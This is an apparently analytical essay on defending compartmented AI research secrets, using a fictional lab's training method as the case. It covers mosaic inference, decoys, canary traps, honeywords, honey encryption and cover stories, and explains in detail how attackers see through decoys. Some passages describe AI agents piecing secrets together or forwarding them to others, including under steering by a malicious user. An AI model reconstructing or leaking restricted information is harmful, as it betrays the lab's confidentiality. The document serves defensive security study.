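# Decoys, chaff and canary traps as defences for compartmented research secrets

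## How a divided research secret is pieced together, and what deception could do about it

Compartmentalisation divides a project's information so that each person or AI system can reach only the part, or compartment, that their own work requires. Intelligence services have long worked this way, and AI laboratories now do so for research. The hope is that a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only part of a technique. But the pieces are related, so a capable reader who collects enough of them can sometimes work out the rest. This is called mosaic inference. Deception is a possible second line of defence. A laboratory that cannot stop a reader from collecting pieces might still influence what the reader concludes from them.

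### What compartments let through

A laboratory's divided secret is usually know-how rather than a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls such know-how an "algorithmic insight": a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. A company can lock a trained model on a server, but an insight sits in code, chat logs and people's heads, and some of the most valuable could be explained in a phone call.

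The RAND team therefore built its recommendations around compartments, which get stricter over five security levels. Level 1 has no compartments. At level 2, managers share sensitive work with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds code words, authorisation lists and logged transfers, and level 4 gives every compartment its own encryption keys. At level 5, people in different compartments work in separate facilities and may not know who their counterparts are.

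Some of this already exists. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI used "information tenting", which limited employees to the projects they had clearance for. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, describes similar practices in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and keeps a secret copy of its analysis code for each evaluation.

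Research compartments cannot be sealed, because the teams need things from one another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a fictional data researcher, Dr Chen. To decide which data to prioritise, she must know how a secret training recipe responds to different mixes. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a shared chat channel. At level 3, somebody inside the recipe's compartment writes her a sanitised summary that covers the effect of the data and leaves out the techniques. This is much better, but Dr Chen still learns something true about the recipe, and so does anyone who reads her files. Level 3 monitoring should flag a person who requests material from many compartments, but it would probably miss a reader who acquires forty such summaries through ordinary work.

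### How much do the pieces really give away?

The mosaic idea comes from intelligence work and American secrecy law. The Nation's *All the King's Horses…* gives the legal scholar David Pozen's definition, that unclassified items "may, in the aggregate, tend to disclose a sensitive or classified fact." According to Lawfare, intelligence staff learn on their first day to keep such items out of ordinary email. *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010) cautions that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of the world, but that people mostly use it as an argument. A laboratory could use it to justify withholding almost anything, so it matters how often the pieces actually combine.

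Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this with AI agents. They split records among several agents so that no single table was sensitive. One agent could match customer numbers to names, another could match numbers to purchases, and a third held insurance claims. An attacking model questioned each agent in turn and combined the answers. In one case, it concluded that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. Across 119 scenarios, some harmful and some benign, the attacker's success rate reached 70% when the defending agents used ordinary step-by-step reasoning about each request.

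That figure is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, so it knew which pieces existed and in what order to ask for them. Someone trying to piece together a research secret has no such plan, and a training method does not divide into tables that can be matched by customer number.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) found a simpler kind of leak, in which agents forward protected information while doing their ordinary work. The study tracked where protected information went in 485 scenarios, with teams of agents arranged in different ways. As teams grew from two agents to larger arrangements, disclosure to the newly added agents rose from 0% to 52.2%, with no attacker involved. A laboratory should probably fix forwarding first, because a reader doesn't need to infer what a colleague has already passed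 on.

### Why a generalist agent is harder to keep in the dark

A specialist in data filtering who reads a note from the scaling team may not see why it matters. This kind of ignorance has always given compartments some protection, but a general-purpose AI agent has much less of it. The agent has working knowledge of every field the secret involves, so it needs fewer pieces to make a good guess.

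It often has access to more pieces, too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant that can read a whole codebase has broader permissions than any of its users, and can reveal restricted code in a suggestion to someone who isn't allowed to see it. Agents can also link sources that nobody thought were connected. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that works out who a poster is by combining a masked conference acceptance email, a post about food near campus and a public list of accepted papers.

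Removing the secret documents from an agent's training data may not be enough. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models trained only on the outcomes of single coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and that models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function linking them. The second result closely resembles recovering a secret formula from experimental results, although the functions were test problems, not research secrets.

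AI agents are easier to contain than people in one respect. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that an agent without programmatic access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives, whereas a human organisation has to rely on training and sanctions. But this limits only which documents an agent can read, not what it can deduce. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates the initial grant of access from control over what the data may influence afterwards, and treats it as an open question how restrictions can stay effective as an agent's work evolves.

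### A fictional example: the Lantern method

Suppose Marlow, a fictional laboratory, has a training method, Lantern, that produces a language model of a given quality with a third of the usual computation. Marlow divides Lantern into five compartments. Lantern's components are invented, but the RAND team's published examples of valuable insights include counterparts to its data filters, training adjustments and scaling rules.

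| Compartment | What it holds | What other teams see in ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data filter | A program that scores documents by difficulty and saves the hard ones for later in training | Storage staff load a second, harder batch of text partway through each run |
| Loss term | An extra penalty in the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce | Engineers need more memory in the later part of a run |
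| Schedule | The penalty and the harder text both start 40% of the way through | Operators save a backup at the 40% mark |
| Scaling rule | A formula that weakens the penalty as models get larger | A budget sheet has an unexplained setting that falls with model size |
| Evaluation results | Scores for every run, including the failures | A progress chart dips after 40% and then climbs steeply |

The core of the secret is that the filter and the penalty each do little alone. The gain appears only when they start together.

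Nothing in the right-hand column reveals this, but a reader who has all five observations can reason as follows. Something begins at 40%, because the backup and the dip coincide there. It uses memory, so it is probably an extra calculation and not just a change of data. Harder text arrives at the same point, so the two changes may depend on each other. The calculation has a strength, which must fall as models grow. Published research might offer a dozen penalties that fit this description. The reader can then try them in small training runs and see which one reproduces the dip and the climb. Such a run is a candidate test, an experiment that shows whether a guessed technique works. A reader who can run candidate tests can guess wrong many times and still find the right answer.

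### Who does the piecing together

A reconstructor is anyone or anything that tries to assemble the secret. Three reconstructors matter for Marlow, and they differ in what they can observe and what they can test.

An outsider with stolen files has a fixed set of documents. The outsider can reread them for months, with the help of any AI model, but cannot ask follow-up questions or watch which documents Marlow's staff take seriously. The outsider tests candidates on their own hardware, out of Marlow's sight, and is limited mainly by money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. They also note that a stolen recipe is worth little to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to use it, although the thief can sell it to someone who has them.

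An insider sees one or two compartments completely and hears a good deal about the others. An engineer on the filter team would spot a false document about the filter almost at once, but might believe one about the scaling rule unless it became obvious that nobody at Marlow was acting on it. Testing is harder for insiders while they work at Marlow, because its machines keep logs and a training run outside someone's remit invites questions. However, an insider can leave for a competitor and run the tests there. The experts RAND consulted were most concerned about human sources, including careless talk by staff.

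The AI agent has legitimate access to fragments and may not be trying to learn the secret. Ogundoyin and Ikram list seven channels through which information leaves an agent's private context: final answers, messages to other agents, requests to tools, results from tools, shared memory, visible reasoning and logs, and finished files. An agent that helps several Marlow teams could come across pieces of Lantern in most of them. It might piece the secret together while answering an innocent question and put the conclusion in its reply, or a user with bad intentions might steer it into doing so. Running small experiments is often part of its job, so a test of a candidate reconstruction can look like routine work. The agent also uses the same material for legitimate research, so a false document that misleads it about the secret can mislead it in that research too.

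### Five measures and what they are for

Marlow could tell its agents to refuse suspicious requests. Patil and colleagues tried this by having defending agents reason about what the questioner might be after. The agents then blocked 89% to 97% of harmful requests, but success on harmless ones fell to 53% to 62%, compared with 65% to 76% under lighter defences. It is hard to persuade a research team to accept that drop, which is part of the appeal of deception.

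Liebowitz, Nepal and colleagues (2022), in *Deception for Cyber Defence*, define deception as trying to manipulate others' beliefs to influence their behaviour. The influence on behaviour matters because Marlow gains nothing from a reconstructor's false belief unless it changes what the reconstructor tries next. Their two historical cases had different purposes. In 1944 the Allies used dummy vehicles, fake radio signals and double agents to draw German forces away from the real landing site in Normandy. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator at a Californian laboratory, wrote fictional defence documents to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace the call. Much of computer security has followed Stoll, using fake servers and files chiefly as tripwires, which raise an alarm when someone uses them. There is therefore less evidence on Marlow's problem, keeping a conclusion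 from someone who already has the files.

A second distinction, drawn in *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (Lu, Wang and Zhao, 2020), is between dissimulation, which hides what is real, and simulation, which shows what is false. A defender can hide something by masking it, repackaging it as something else, or "dazzling", which blurs its key features without removing them. A defender can show something false by imitating a real thing, inventing a new one, or setting out a decoy, a false item that draws attention from the true one. The five measures in the table use both methods.

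| Measure | What Marlow would do | Method | Main aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover story | Describe Lantern to other teams as a project to save memory | Repackages the real purpose under a false one | Mislead the reader |
| Planted false result | File a report that the penalty damages large models | Displays the false | Mislead the reader |
| Chaff | Store the real recipe among many false ones | Displays the false, to conceal the real | Raise the reader's costs |
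| Marked copies (a canary trap) | Give each recipient a slightly different version of the schedule | Displays small falsehoods or harmless variations | Identify a leaker |
| Noise | Shift evaluation scores by small random amounts before release | Conceals the real by blurring it | Hide the truth |

A planted result can be a false failure as easily as a false success. In the RAND team's scheme for coding its expert discussions, knowing what does not work counts as part of an insight. Someone piecing the secret together who believes that an approach does not work may never spend money on it.

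The aims also determine what happens when the reader notices the deception. Lu and colleagues say a target may believe, suspect or disbelieve a deception, and they count disbelief as total failure. That is right for a cover story or a planted result, which may even point towards the truth once exposed, but it seems too strong for chaff and noise. Marlow could announce that most of the recipes in a folder are false, or that its published scores contain random error, and the reader would still have to separate true from false. How much work that takes depends on the number of decoys and the resources needed to test each candidate.

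Canary traps are the only deliberate misinformation among the measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for protecting insights. They appear at level 4, under threat detection and incident response, which is the right place for them because they attribute leaks but do not by themselves prevent inference. Suppose one Marlow engineer's copy of the schedule gives the starting point as 41% instead of 40%. The engineer still learns that something important begins about two-fifths of the way through training, which is most of what someone piecing the secret together needs. If "41%" later turns up at a competitor, Marlow can work out whose copy it came from, and this risk may discourage an insider who knows about the marks. But Marlow cannot trace an agent this way if it deduces the schedule from a backup time and a dip in a chart, because it has not used a marked copy.

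## When decoys slow reconstruction, and when they do not

Marlow can estimate how much decoys would slow a reader down before it writes any. The estimate depends on the number of decoys, the strength of any other evidence pointing to the real item, and the cost of testing a candidate. Rough figures are enough, because the results range from a few thousand dollars of extra work to a few million.

### One real recipe among many false ones

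Suppose a thief has copied a folder that holds the real Lantern recipe and k decoys, and knows that exactly one recipe is real. If nothing distinguishes them, the thief picks the real one with probability 1/(k + 1). If other evidence favours the real recipe over each decoy by a factor of L, the probability becomes

L / (L + k).

With 99 decoys and no other evidence, L is 1 and the thief has a 1% chance of picking the real recipe. Then the thief learns from engineers' requests that Lantern needs extra memory late in a run. If the real recipe mentions this and only one decoy in ten does, L is 10. About ten decoys still fit, so the thief is choosing among roughly eleven recipes and has a 9% chance. Two more independent clues of the same strength raise L to 1,000 and the chance to 91%.

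| Independent tenfold clues | L | Chance of picking the real recipe among 99 decoys | Decoys needed to bring the chance back to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| One | 10 | 9% | 990 |
| Two | 100 | 50% | 9,900 |
| Three | 1,000 | 91% | 99,000 |

Each decoy gives a thief one more candidate to check, and Marlow has to write it, or at least generate and store it. But one overheard remark may let the thief cut the number of candidates tenfold.

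The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem. Turing (2015) called the theorem the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that became public much later. Codebreakers started with the odds on a theory and multiplied them by a factor for each piece of evidence. To add instead of multiply, they used a logarithmic unit, the deciban. A clue that multiplies the odds by ten adds 10 decibans. With Lantern hidden among 99 decoys, the thief starts at −20 decibans, and doubling the decoys lowers that by another 3.

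Turing was careful about independence, because the factors multiply only if, given whether a recipe is real, one clue doesn't change the probability of another. Suppose the thief notices that Marlow's staff often open one recipe and often comment on it. Any document that people open a lot will collect comments, so these are closer to one clue than two, and a thief who counts both will be overconfident. The formula also assumes that the real recipe is in the folder. If Marlow keeps it elsewhere, a thief using the formula will become more and more certain that the best decoy is real.

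### What gives the real item away

Decoys vary in quality, so a single L is a simplification. *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword* (Su, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the general version for fake passwords stored beside a real one. For each item, let P be the probability that the real source would produce it and Q the probability that the decoy generator would. The probability that an item is the real one is its P/Q divided by the sum of P/Q over all items in the list.

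They illustrate the ratios with made-up probabilities. Users choose "123456" 5% of the time, but the generator produces it 10% of the time, so its ratio is 0.5. Users choose "p@ssword" 4% of the time, but the generator produces it only 1% of the time, so its ratio is 4. The other two passwords have ratios of 1.5 and 0.5. If a thief found these four in one list, "p@ssword" would have a 4/6.5, or 62%, chance of being the real one. "123456" would have only an 8% chance, although it is the most popular of the four. A thief in Marlow's folder should likewise look for the recipe that Marlow's researchers were much more likely to write than the decoy generator was, rather than the most plausible recipe.

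A defender needs more decoys if they are poor. Some passwords are much more popular than others, and Su and colleagues consider a generator that ignores this and draws every possible password equally often. They calculate that holding the best possible attacker to a 20% success rate then takes a list of 175 passwords, compared with five if the decoys were perfect.

If the generator could never have produced the real item, an attacker who understands the generator will recognise the real item at once, however many decoys surround it. Su and colleagues consider a generator that copies its decoys from a sample of real passwords. Even if all passwords are equally common and the sample is as large as the number of possible passwords, about 37% of them will be missing from the sample, so the attacker succeeds at least 37% of the time.

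The real Lantern recipe probably has details of this kind, such as a workaround for a fault in one batch of chips, which a generator is unlikely to invent. Marlow may find it easier to cut such details from the real recipe than to fake them convincingly a hundred times, although a colleague who needs the workaround will then have to ask for it.

Outside knowledge also helps attackers pick out decoys. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (L. Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) studies attackers who already know the same users' passwords at other sites. When a password came from a password manager, decoys were deceptive only if the defender generated them with the same program as the user, and an attacker who has seen several of the user's passwords may identify that program better than the defender can. A competitor who has read Marlow's papers for years has a similar advantage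 over a decoy writer who joined last month.

### Decoys that have to fit together

Lantern's five compartments seem to help Marlow. Suppose each one holds a real fragment and three decoys. The reader must choose one of the four fragments in each compartment, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, only one of them true. Marlow needs only fifteen decoys to create them.

But the fragments have to agree with one another. If the schedule starts at 40% and the progress chart dips at 60%, at least one of them is probably false. Five fragments form ten pairs, and the reader can check them all. If two real fragments always look consistent, and a pair with at least one false fragment looks consistent 30% of the time, independently of the other pairs, then a combination with one false fragment has four such pairs and survives with a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Combinations with two or more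 false fragments have more of these pairs and are even less likely to survive.

| False fragments in the combination | Number of combinations | Pairs that include a false fragment | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 90 | 7 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 270 | 9 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 405 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 243 | 10 | 0.001 |

The reader should therefore expect an average of about 0.15 false combinations to survive out of 1,023. At least 85% of the time, only the true combination survives. When a false one does survive, it usually has four of its five fragments right. Adding more decoys of the same kind barely helps the defender. With nine decoys in each compartment there are 100,000 combinations, but only about 1.2 false ones survive on average.

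The result depends heavily on the assumption that false pairs look consistent 30% of the time. At 60%, about 11 of the 1,023 false combinations survive. The result also depends on the checks being independent, but a vague decoy might agree with everything, and a decoy with the wrong starting point might clash with everything. If the four checks on a single false fragment always passed or failed together, an average of 4.5 combinations with one false fragment would survive, instead of 0.12.

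Assuming that real fragments always agree makes the reader's task look easier than it is, because research records contain typing errors, old versions and other mistakes. If a real pair looked consistent 90% of the time, the true combination would pass all ten checks only 35% of the time. A sensible reader would then score the combinations and keep the best few, which takes more work and leaves more room for error.

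Marlow could instead write the fifteen decoys as three coherent sets, each describing a complete false technique whose filter, penalty, schedule, scaling rule and test results fit together. All three sets would pass every check, leaving the reader with four complete techniques and about a one-in-four chance of choosing the true one. The exact chance is slightly lower because a mixture of two sets will occasionally pass too. This protects the secret much better than 1,023 combinations that contradict themselves.

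It is still fragile, because coherent sets are hard to write and k is only 3. A single tenfold clue raises the reader's chance from 25% to 10/13, or 77%. Marlow would need 30 coherent decoy sets to bring it back to 25%. Each set must also stay consistent as the project changes, so whoever maintains them needs to know every compartment, which makes that person a very good target for a thief.

### What it costs to try the candidates

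So far, we have considered a reader who can only read the recipes. A reader who can also test them needs only to choose which to try first, not to decide which is real.

Suppose one of 100 candidates works, and a test always identifies it. A reader who tries them in random order needs (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 tests on average. At $2,000 per test, the average cost is $101,000. That would stop the amateur at the bottom of the RAND team's scale of attackers, but a state operation could easily afford it.

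By the same calculation, each extra decoy adds half a test to the thief's average, or $1,000. If a convincing decoy costs Marlow more than that to write, maintain and keep away from colleagues, Marlow spends more on it than the thief does. It might still be worth it if Marlow has far more money than the thief, or if the delay is valuable in itself. The delay is easy to overestimate, though, because tests can run in parallel. If a test takes a day, 50.5 tests in sequence take about seven weeks, but a thief with enough machines can run all 100 at once for $200,000 and finish the next day.

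Few readers would test the candidates in random order. If the clues let a reader rank them so that the real one has an 80% chance of being among the first ten, and is otherwise equally likely to be anywhere among the remaining 90, the average falls to 15.5 tests. Running smaller experiments lowers the total cost further, and AI agents are making those experiments cheaper.

| What the reader does | Average number of tests | Average cost |
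| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests in random order at $2,000 each | 50.5 | $101,000 |
| Ranks first, then tests at $2,000 each | 15.5 | $31,000 |
| Ranks first, then tests at $200 each | 15.5 | $3,100 |
| Screens all 100 at $100 each, then runs $2,000 tests on the best ten | 100 small and 5.5 large | $21,000 |

The last row optimistically assumes that the small screening runs always leave the real technique in the best ten, but some techniques help only in large models. Chance variation between runs also makes testing harder. Lantern cuts computation by two thirds, which should be obvious in a single run, but a reader looking for a 1% improvement needs repeated runs, and detecting an improvement half that size takes about four times as many.

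How the parts of a technique interact matters more than I would expect from the decoy count alone.

Decoys give more protection to a technique whose parts are useless separately. Lantern has four ingredients (the filter, penalty, schedule and scaling rule), and the reader sees four versions of each. If each ingredient gave a gain of its own, the reader could test them one at a time, which would take an average of 2.5 tests per ingredient, or ten tests and $20,000 in total. But the filter and penalty work only when they start together, so the reader has to get the filter, penalty and schedule right at once. Those three have 64 possible combinations, and finding the right one takes 32.5 tests on average. The scaling rule takes another 2.5 tests, which can wait until the reader trains larger models. The total is 35 tests, or $70,000.

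Checking for consistency before testing removes most of that protection. If the reader has already reduced 1,024 combinations to one or two, a single $2,000 test is usually enough to identify the right one. Even three coherent decoy sets leave only four candidates, which take an average of 2.5 tests and $5,000 to resolve. Those sets are a serious obstacle only if each test is expensive. If the technique showed its value only in a $2 million training run, testing the same four candidates would cost an average of $5 million.

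### Chaffing and winnowing

Cryptographers have designed systems in which decoys work even against an attacker who knows the decoys are there. *Chaffing and Winnowing* (Rivest, 1998) describes how two people who share a secret key can keep a message confidential while sending it in readable form.

1. The sender cuts the message into numbered packets.
2. The sender uses the key to compute a message authentication code for each packet. This is a short string that depends on the packet's number, its content and the key.
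3. The sender adds chaff, which consists of packets with the same numbers, believable contents and random codes. Somebody else can do this, because it doesn't require the key.
4. The receiver recomputes each code with the key and discards every packet whose code is wrong. Rivest calls this step winnowing.

In Rivest's example, one packet gives a time of 7PM and a chaff packet with the same serial number gives 6PM. The authentication codes on both packets look random to an eavesdropper, but the receiver will almost never accept chaff by mistake, since a random 64-bit code has about one chance in 10¹⁹ of being right.

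Without the key, an eavesdropper cannot sort packets by their codes but can still sort them by content. Rivest points out that random characters would be easy to spot among English sentences. One solution is to put a single bit in each packet and pair each real packet with a fake one carrying the opposite bit. The packets then contain every possible message of that length, so their content does not reveal the real one. A more efficient version first scrambles the message so that nobody can recover any of it without all the blocks. With 64 blocks and one fake for each, there are 2⁶⁴ possible selections, or about 18 billion billion, and getting most of the blocks right does not help.

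Marlow could use a key to let its own staff remove decoys automatically. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyed filter that does this for false facts in a database, on the assumption that a thief will not pay experts to check them. But Marlow's recipes resemble Rivest's English sentences more than his single bits, because a thief without the key can read, compare and run them. The scrambled version would withstand private testing, because the thief would have no manageable list of candidates to test. But colleagues without the key couldn't read it either, so Marlow might as well encrypt the folder.

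### Honeywords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) uses decoys to detect a stolen password file. For each user, a website stores hashes of perhaps twenty passwords, one real and the rest invented. A hash is easy to compute from a password but hard to reverse. A separate, better-protected server, the honeychecker, holds only the position of the real password in each user's list.

When someone logs in, the website hashes the password they typed and looks for the hash in the list. If it isn't there, the login fails. If it is in position 7, say, the website sends that number to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the real password is in a different position. The user has never seen the invented passwords and is unlikely to type one by accident. If a thief steals the list, reverses all twenty hashes and can't tell the decoys from the real password, they have a 5% chance of choosing correctly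 and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

Decoy passwords are rarely indistinguishable from real ones. Juels and Rivest cite "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a person who knows physics might choose but a generator almost certainly would not. Detection can tolerate this flaw better than concealment can. A thief who picks the real password 75% of the time and breaks into ten accounts still has a 94% chance of setting off at least one alarm. Even so, Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that no major authentication platform has adopted honeywords, and they list decoy quality, integration and reliability as problems that need more research.

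Honeywords also work only if the thief has to test the passwords at a login page that the owner watches. This second condition matters more for Marlow. Juels and Rivest describe how it fails when the user has the same password at another website, where the thief can try the whole list. That website treats the decoys as ordinary wrong passwords, so no alarm goes off, and the thief needs a little more than ten attempts on average. An outsider with stolen recipes can likewise test them on their own computers without setting off an alarm.

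The condition can hold for an insider or an AI agent that has to run experiments on Marlow's machines. Marlow could give its job scheduler a list of settings that appear only in decoy recipes and raise an alarm when a training run uses them. The settings would have to be ones an honest researcher would seldom choose independently. This would catch some candidate tests, but only until the insider leaves.

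### Honey encryption

A thief who steals an ordinary password-protected file can try every likely password. Wrong ones produce garbage, so the right one stands out. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) proposed a way to make wrong passwords produce believable decoys instead.

Suppose Marlow wants to protect one number, Lantern's 40% starting point, and considers every whole percentage from 1 to 100 equally believable. An encoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal stretches, one for each percentage. It picks a random point in the stretch for 40%, such as 0.3962, and Marlow encrypts that point with a password. The right password recovers 0.3962, which decodes to 40%. A wrong password gives some other point, perhaps 0.7318, which decodes to 74%. A thief who tries every password gets a long list of equally believable percentages.

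More likely messages get longer stretches of the line. In the data Juels and Ristenpart use for bank card PINs, almost 11% of people chose "1234", so it takes up almost 11% of the line. For card account numbers, they prove that if 1% of people use the most common password, even a thief with unlimited computing power has only about a 1% chance of recovering the right number, because the thief can do no better than guess the password.

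The encoder has to remove every sign that could expose a decoy. For example, a private key for RSA, a widely used encryption method, consists of two large prime numbers. A simple encoder would turn most wrong passwords into numbers that are not prime, and the thief could rule out those passwords with a quick calculation. Juels and Ristenpart designed an encoder that yields only primes, but its output for one key takes up about 4.5 megabytes.

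More complicated messages proved harder to fake. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Probability Model Transforming Encoders Against Encoding Attacks*, attacked systems that protected genomic data and password vaults (collections of one person's passwords). For genomic data, a simple machine-learning classifier told real from decoy with 77% to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For vaults, accuracy was about 99%, and the attack needed no knowledge of real vaults. One encoder recorded the patterns that a person's passwords followed, then the passwords themselves. Its decoys often included patterns that no password used, which never happened in real vaults.

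If all decoys were alike, 99% accuracy against one decoy would mean an L of about 100, enough to give a thief an even chance of finding the real vault among 99 decoys. Cheng and colleagues repaired the encoders and cut this attack's accuracy to at most 52.56%. The repair removes traces of how the encoder works, but it cannot correct a poor model of what real vaults contain. A model of real research techniques would be much harder to build, because valuable techniques are usually ones nobody expected.

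Even a perfect encoder would not protect Lantern from a thief who can test the candidates. Juels and Ristenpart state that their guarantee fails when the attacker has other information about the message. For example, anyone who holds an RSA public key can check candidates for the matching private key without contacting the owner. Juels and Ristenpart therefore do not recommend the method for the keys of ordinary secure websites. A thief can check candidates for a training method in a similar way, by running each one to see whether it trains a good model with less computation.

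Honey encryption suits secrets that a thief can check only with the owner's system. *Practically Secure Honey Password Vaults*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, says that decoys in a password vault make offline guessing infeasible and force the attacker to verify passwords online. It also notes that earlier studies trained and tested their systems on only 276 vaults, so the evidence is thin even for password vaults. Marlow could reasonably protect the passwords to its compartments this way, because a thief would have to try them on Marlow's own login page.

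## Writing cover stories and planting false technical results

Marlow could write one false account instead of many decoys, and put all its effort into making it believable. The account could describe a whole project (a cover story) or a single finding (a planted result). Governments have used both against one another for decades. Court testimony, official manuals and memoirs show fairly well how people make them, but it is usually much harder to find out whether they worked.

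### The American rules

The US Department of Defense runs some of its most secret work as special access programmes, which have tighter controls than ordinary classified projects. It admits the existence of only some of these programmes, and the rest are known as unacknowledged programmes. A company working on an unacknowledged programme still has to hire engineers, rent a building and buy equipment without revealing that the programme exists. The department's draft rules for contractors, the *Special Access Program Supplement to the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1992), therefore allowed cover stories.

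*Cover Stories*, a Federation of American Scientists newsletter article from that summer, quotes the draft's two requirements. People have to find the cover story credible, and it must give away nothing about what the contract is really for.

The two tests are in tension. The easiest story to believe is one close to the truth, because the staff, equipment and suppliers already fit it. But such a story also gives an uncleared person a rough idea of where to look. If Marlow describes Lantern as a project to save memory during training, a reader who sees through the story still knows that the secret relates to training.

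The Department of Defense (1995) issued the finished supplement three years later, and it shows how much ordinary paperwork can expose a secret programme. It defines "program sensitive information" as unclassified material that "could indirectly disclose the actual nature of the Program", which describes mosaic inference. Security officers train staff to write performance reviews that leave the secret out, and they check the write-ups for staff awards. Patent applications go through the programme's security officer. Anyone who has ever worked on the programme must submit articles and talks about it for review before publication.

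Some of the precautions are small. According to the Federation's article, staff on certain programmes answered a telephone number known as a Hello Line with "Good Morning" or "Hello", never with the company's name. The Department of Defense's *DoD Special Access Program (SAP) Security Manual* (2015) barred guards at unacknowledged sites from using federal identity cards to identify visitors, presumably because the cards would reveal the customer.

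The rules have become firmer over time. In 2004 the Department of Defense turned the supplement's tables of optional measures into requirements, and the 2015 manual replaced them. The current version, the department's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025), took effect in January 2025 and still has sections on reviewing material before release and on closing down a programme.

### Keeping the story straight

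In *Cover in Unconventional Operations*, a once-secret CIA essay from about 1961, McCadden argues that planners should choose the cover before an operation starts. Staff must then work in a way that fits the cover, even when that is slower, and everyone responsible for carrying out the plan must know the story beforehand. Because this burden is so heavy, McCadden thought operations should be run secretly only when the national interest clearly required it.

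The main danger is improvising a cover story. McCadden gives the example of a "private citizen" who pays cash for expensive equipment. The cash hides the buyer's identity, but it also starts gossip among local businesses, which may conclude that the government is the buyer. An improvised story could easily backfire at Marlow too. If a colleague asks why Lantern's runs need extra memory and an engineer on the project blames a bug in the logging code, the colleague may offer to fix a bug that doesn't exist.

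Marlow would therefore need one person to keep a list of every claim in the cover story and everyone who has heard it. It would also need a way for people who know the truth to recognise one another, or they may deceive each other for months. The 1995 supplement describes a solution called a "third-party introduction", in which someone who knows both people's access confirms it to them.

Databases can do part of this work automatically. In a multilevel database, every value has a security level, and users see only values at or below their own clearance. An uncleared user who finds a project's purpose blank, or cannot fill it in, learns that something secret is there. Designers therefore let the database hold two rows for the same project, one true and one false. *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1992) discusses this technique. An uncleared Marlow engineer who looked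 up Lantern would see the cover story, and a cleared one would see both versions with their levels. Making everything else agree with the false row is harder. Suppose Lantern's real budget is $9 million and the false row gives $2 million. If uncleared staff can also see the department's true total, they can add up the rows and find $7 million missing.

### Who approves the story, who hears the truth and when it ends

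A defence contractor cannot release information about a special access programme on its own authority. Under the 1995 rules, the programme's security officer reviews the material with a public affairs officer who knows about the programme, if there is one. The government's programme manager then decides whether to release it. Marlow could similarly separate writing a cover story from approving it. The Lantern team knows best which story would work, but it also gains most from secrecy, so somebody outside the team should approve the story and be able to withdraw it.

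It is harder to decide who else should know about a deception. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Draft Order on Secrecy* describes how the Pentagon ran a deception programme during at least three tests of an experimental missile interceptor in the early 1980s and told no member of Congress. Officials confirmed this only after the *New York Times* reported it in 1993, although some of the newspaper's other allegations were apparently wrong. The Federation wanted the government to stop treating cover stories as a standard security option.

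Congress now hears about more of these programmes. The Federation of American Scientists explains elsewhere that the Pentagon must report unacknowledged programmes to Congress, but may tell only eight senior members about the most sensitive, or "waived", ones. Marlow's equivalent would be to tell at least a few people on its board and among its outside evaluators, because the Lantern team is badly placed to judge the harm to colleagues and regulators who are misled.

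Planners also need to consider how a cover story will end. McCadden points out that some large operations can stay hidden only up to a certain stage, so planners should ask whether a temporary story is worth the trouble and the consequences of exposure. When a special access programme closes, contractors return their material and staff are told that their duty of secrecy continues, even if the information has appeared in public. The 2015 manual adds a termination plan, which the programme's security officer must approve.

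For a research laboratory, the false statements are the bigger problem. They will still be in Marlow's design notes and training guides after a competitor has published something like Lantern and the secret no longer matters. Unless someone uses the list of claims to correct them, an engineer may build on one years later.

### Flerov's visit to the library

A well-written cover story can still fail if it leaves something unexplained. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to the university library in Voronezh to read foreign physics journals. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how Western physicists had responded. He found no response and hardly anything on nuclear fission at all. The best-known Western researchers had stopped publishing on it. Flerov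 concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April to urge a Soviet effort. David Holloway describes this episode in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

Physicists in the United States started withholding fission papers in 1940. This kept their results from readers like the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, but they gave no innocent explanation for the gap in the journals. Flerov correctly inferred from the gap that the Americans were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin about it in 1942. His letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had already sent Moscow reports on British bomb research.

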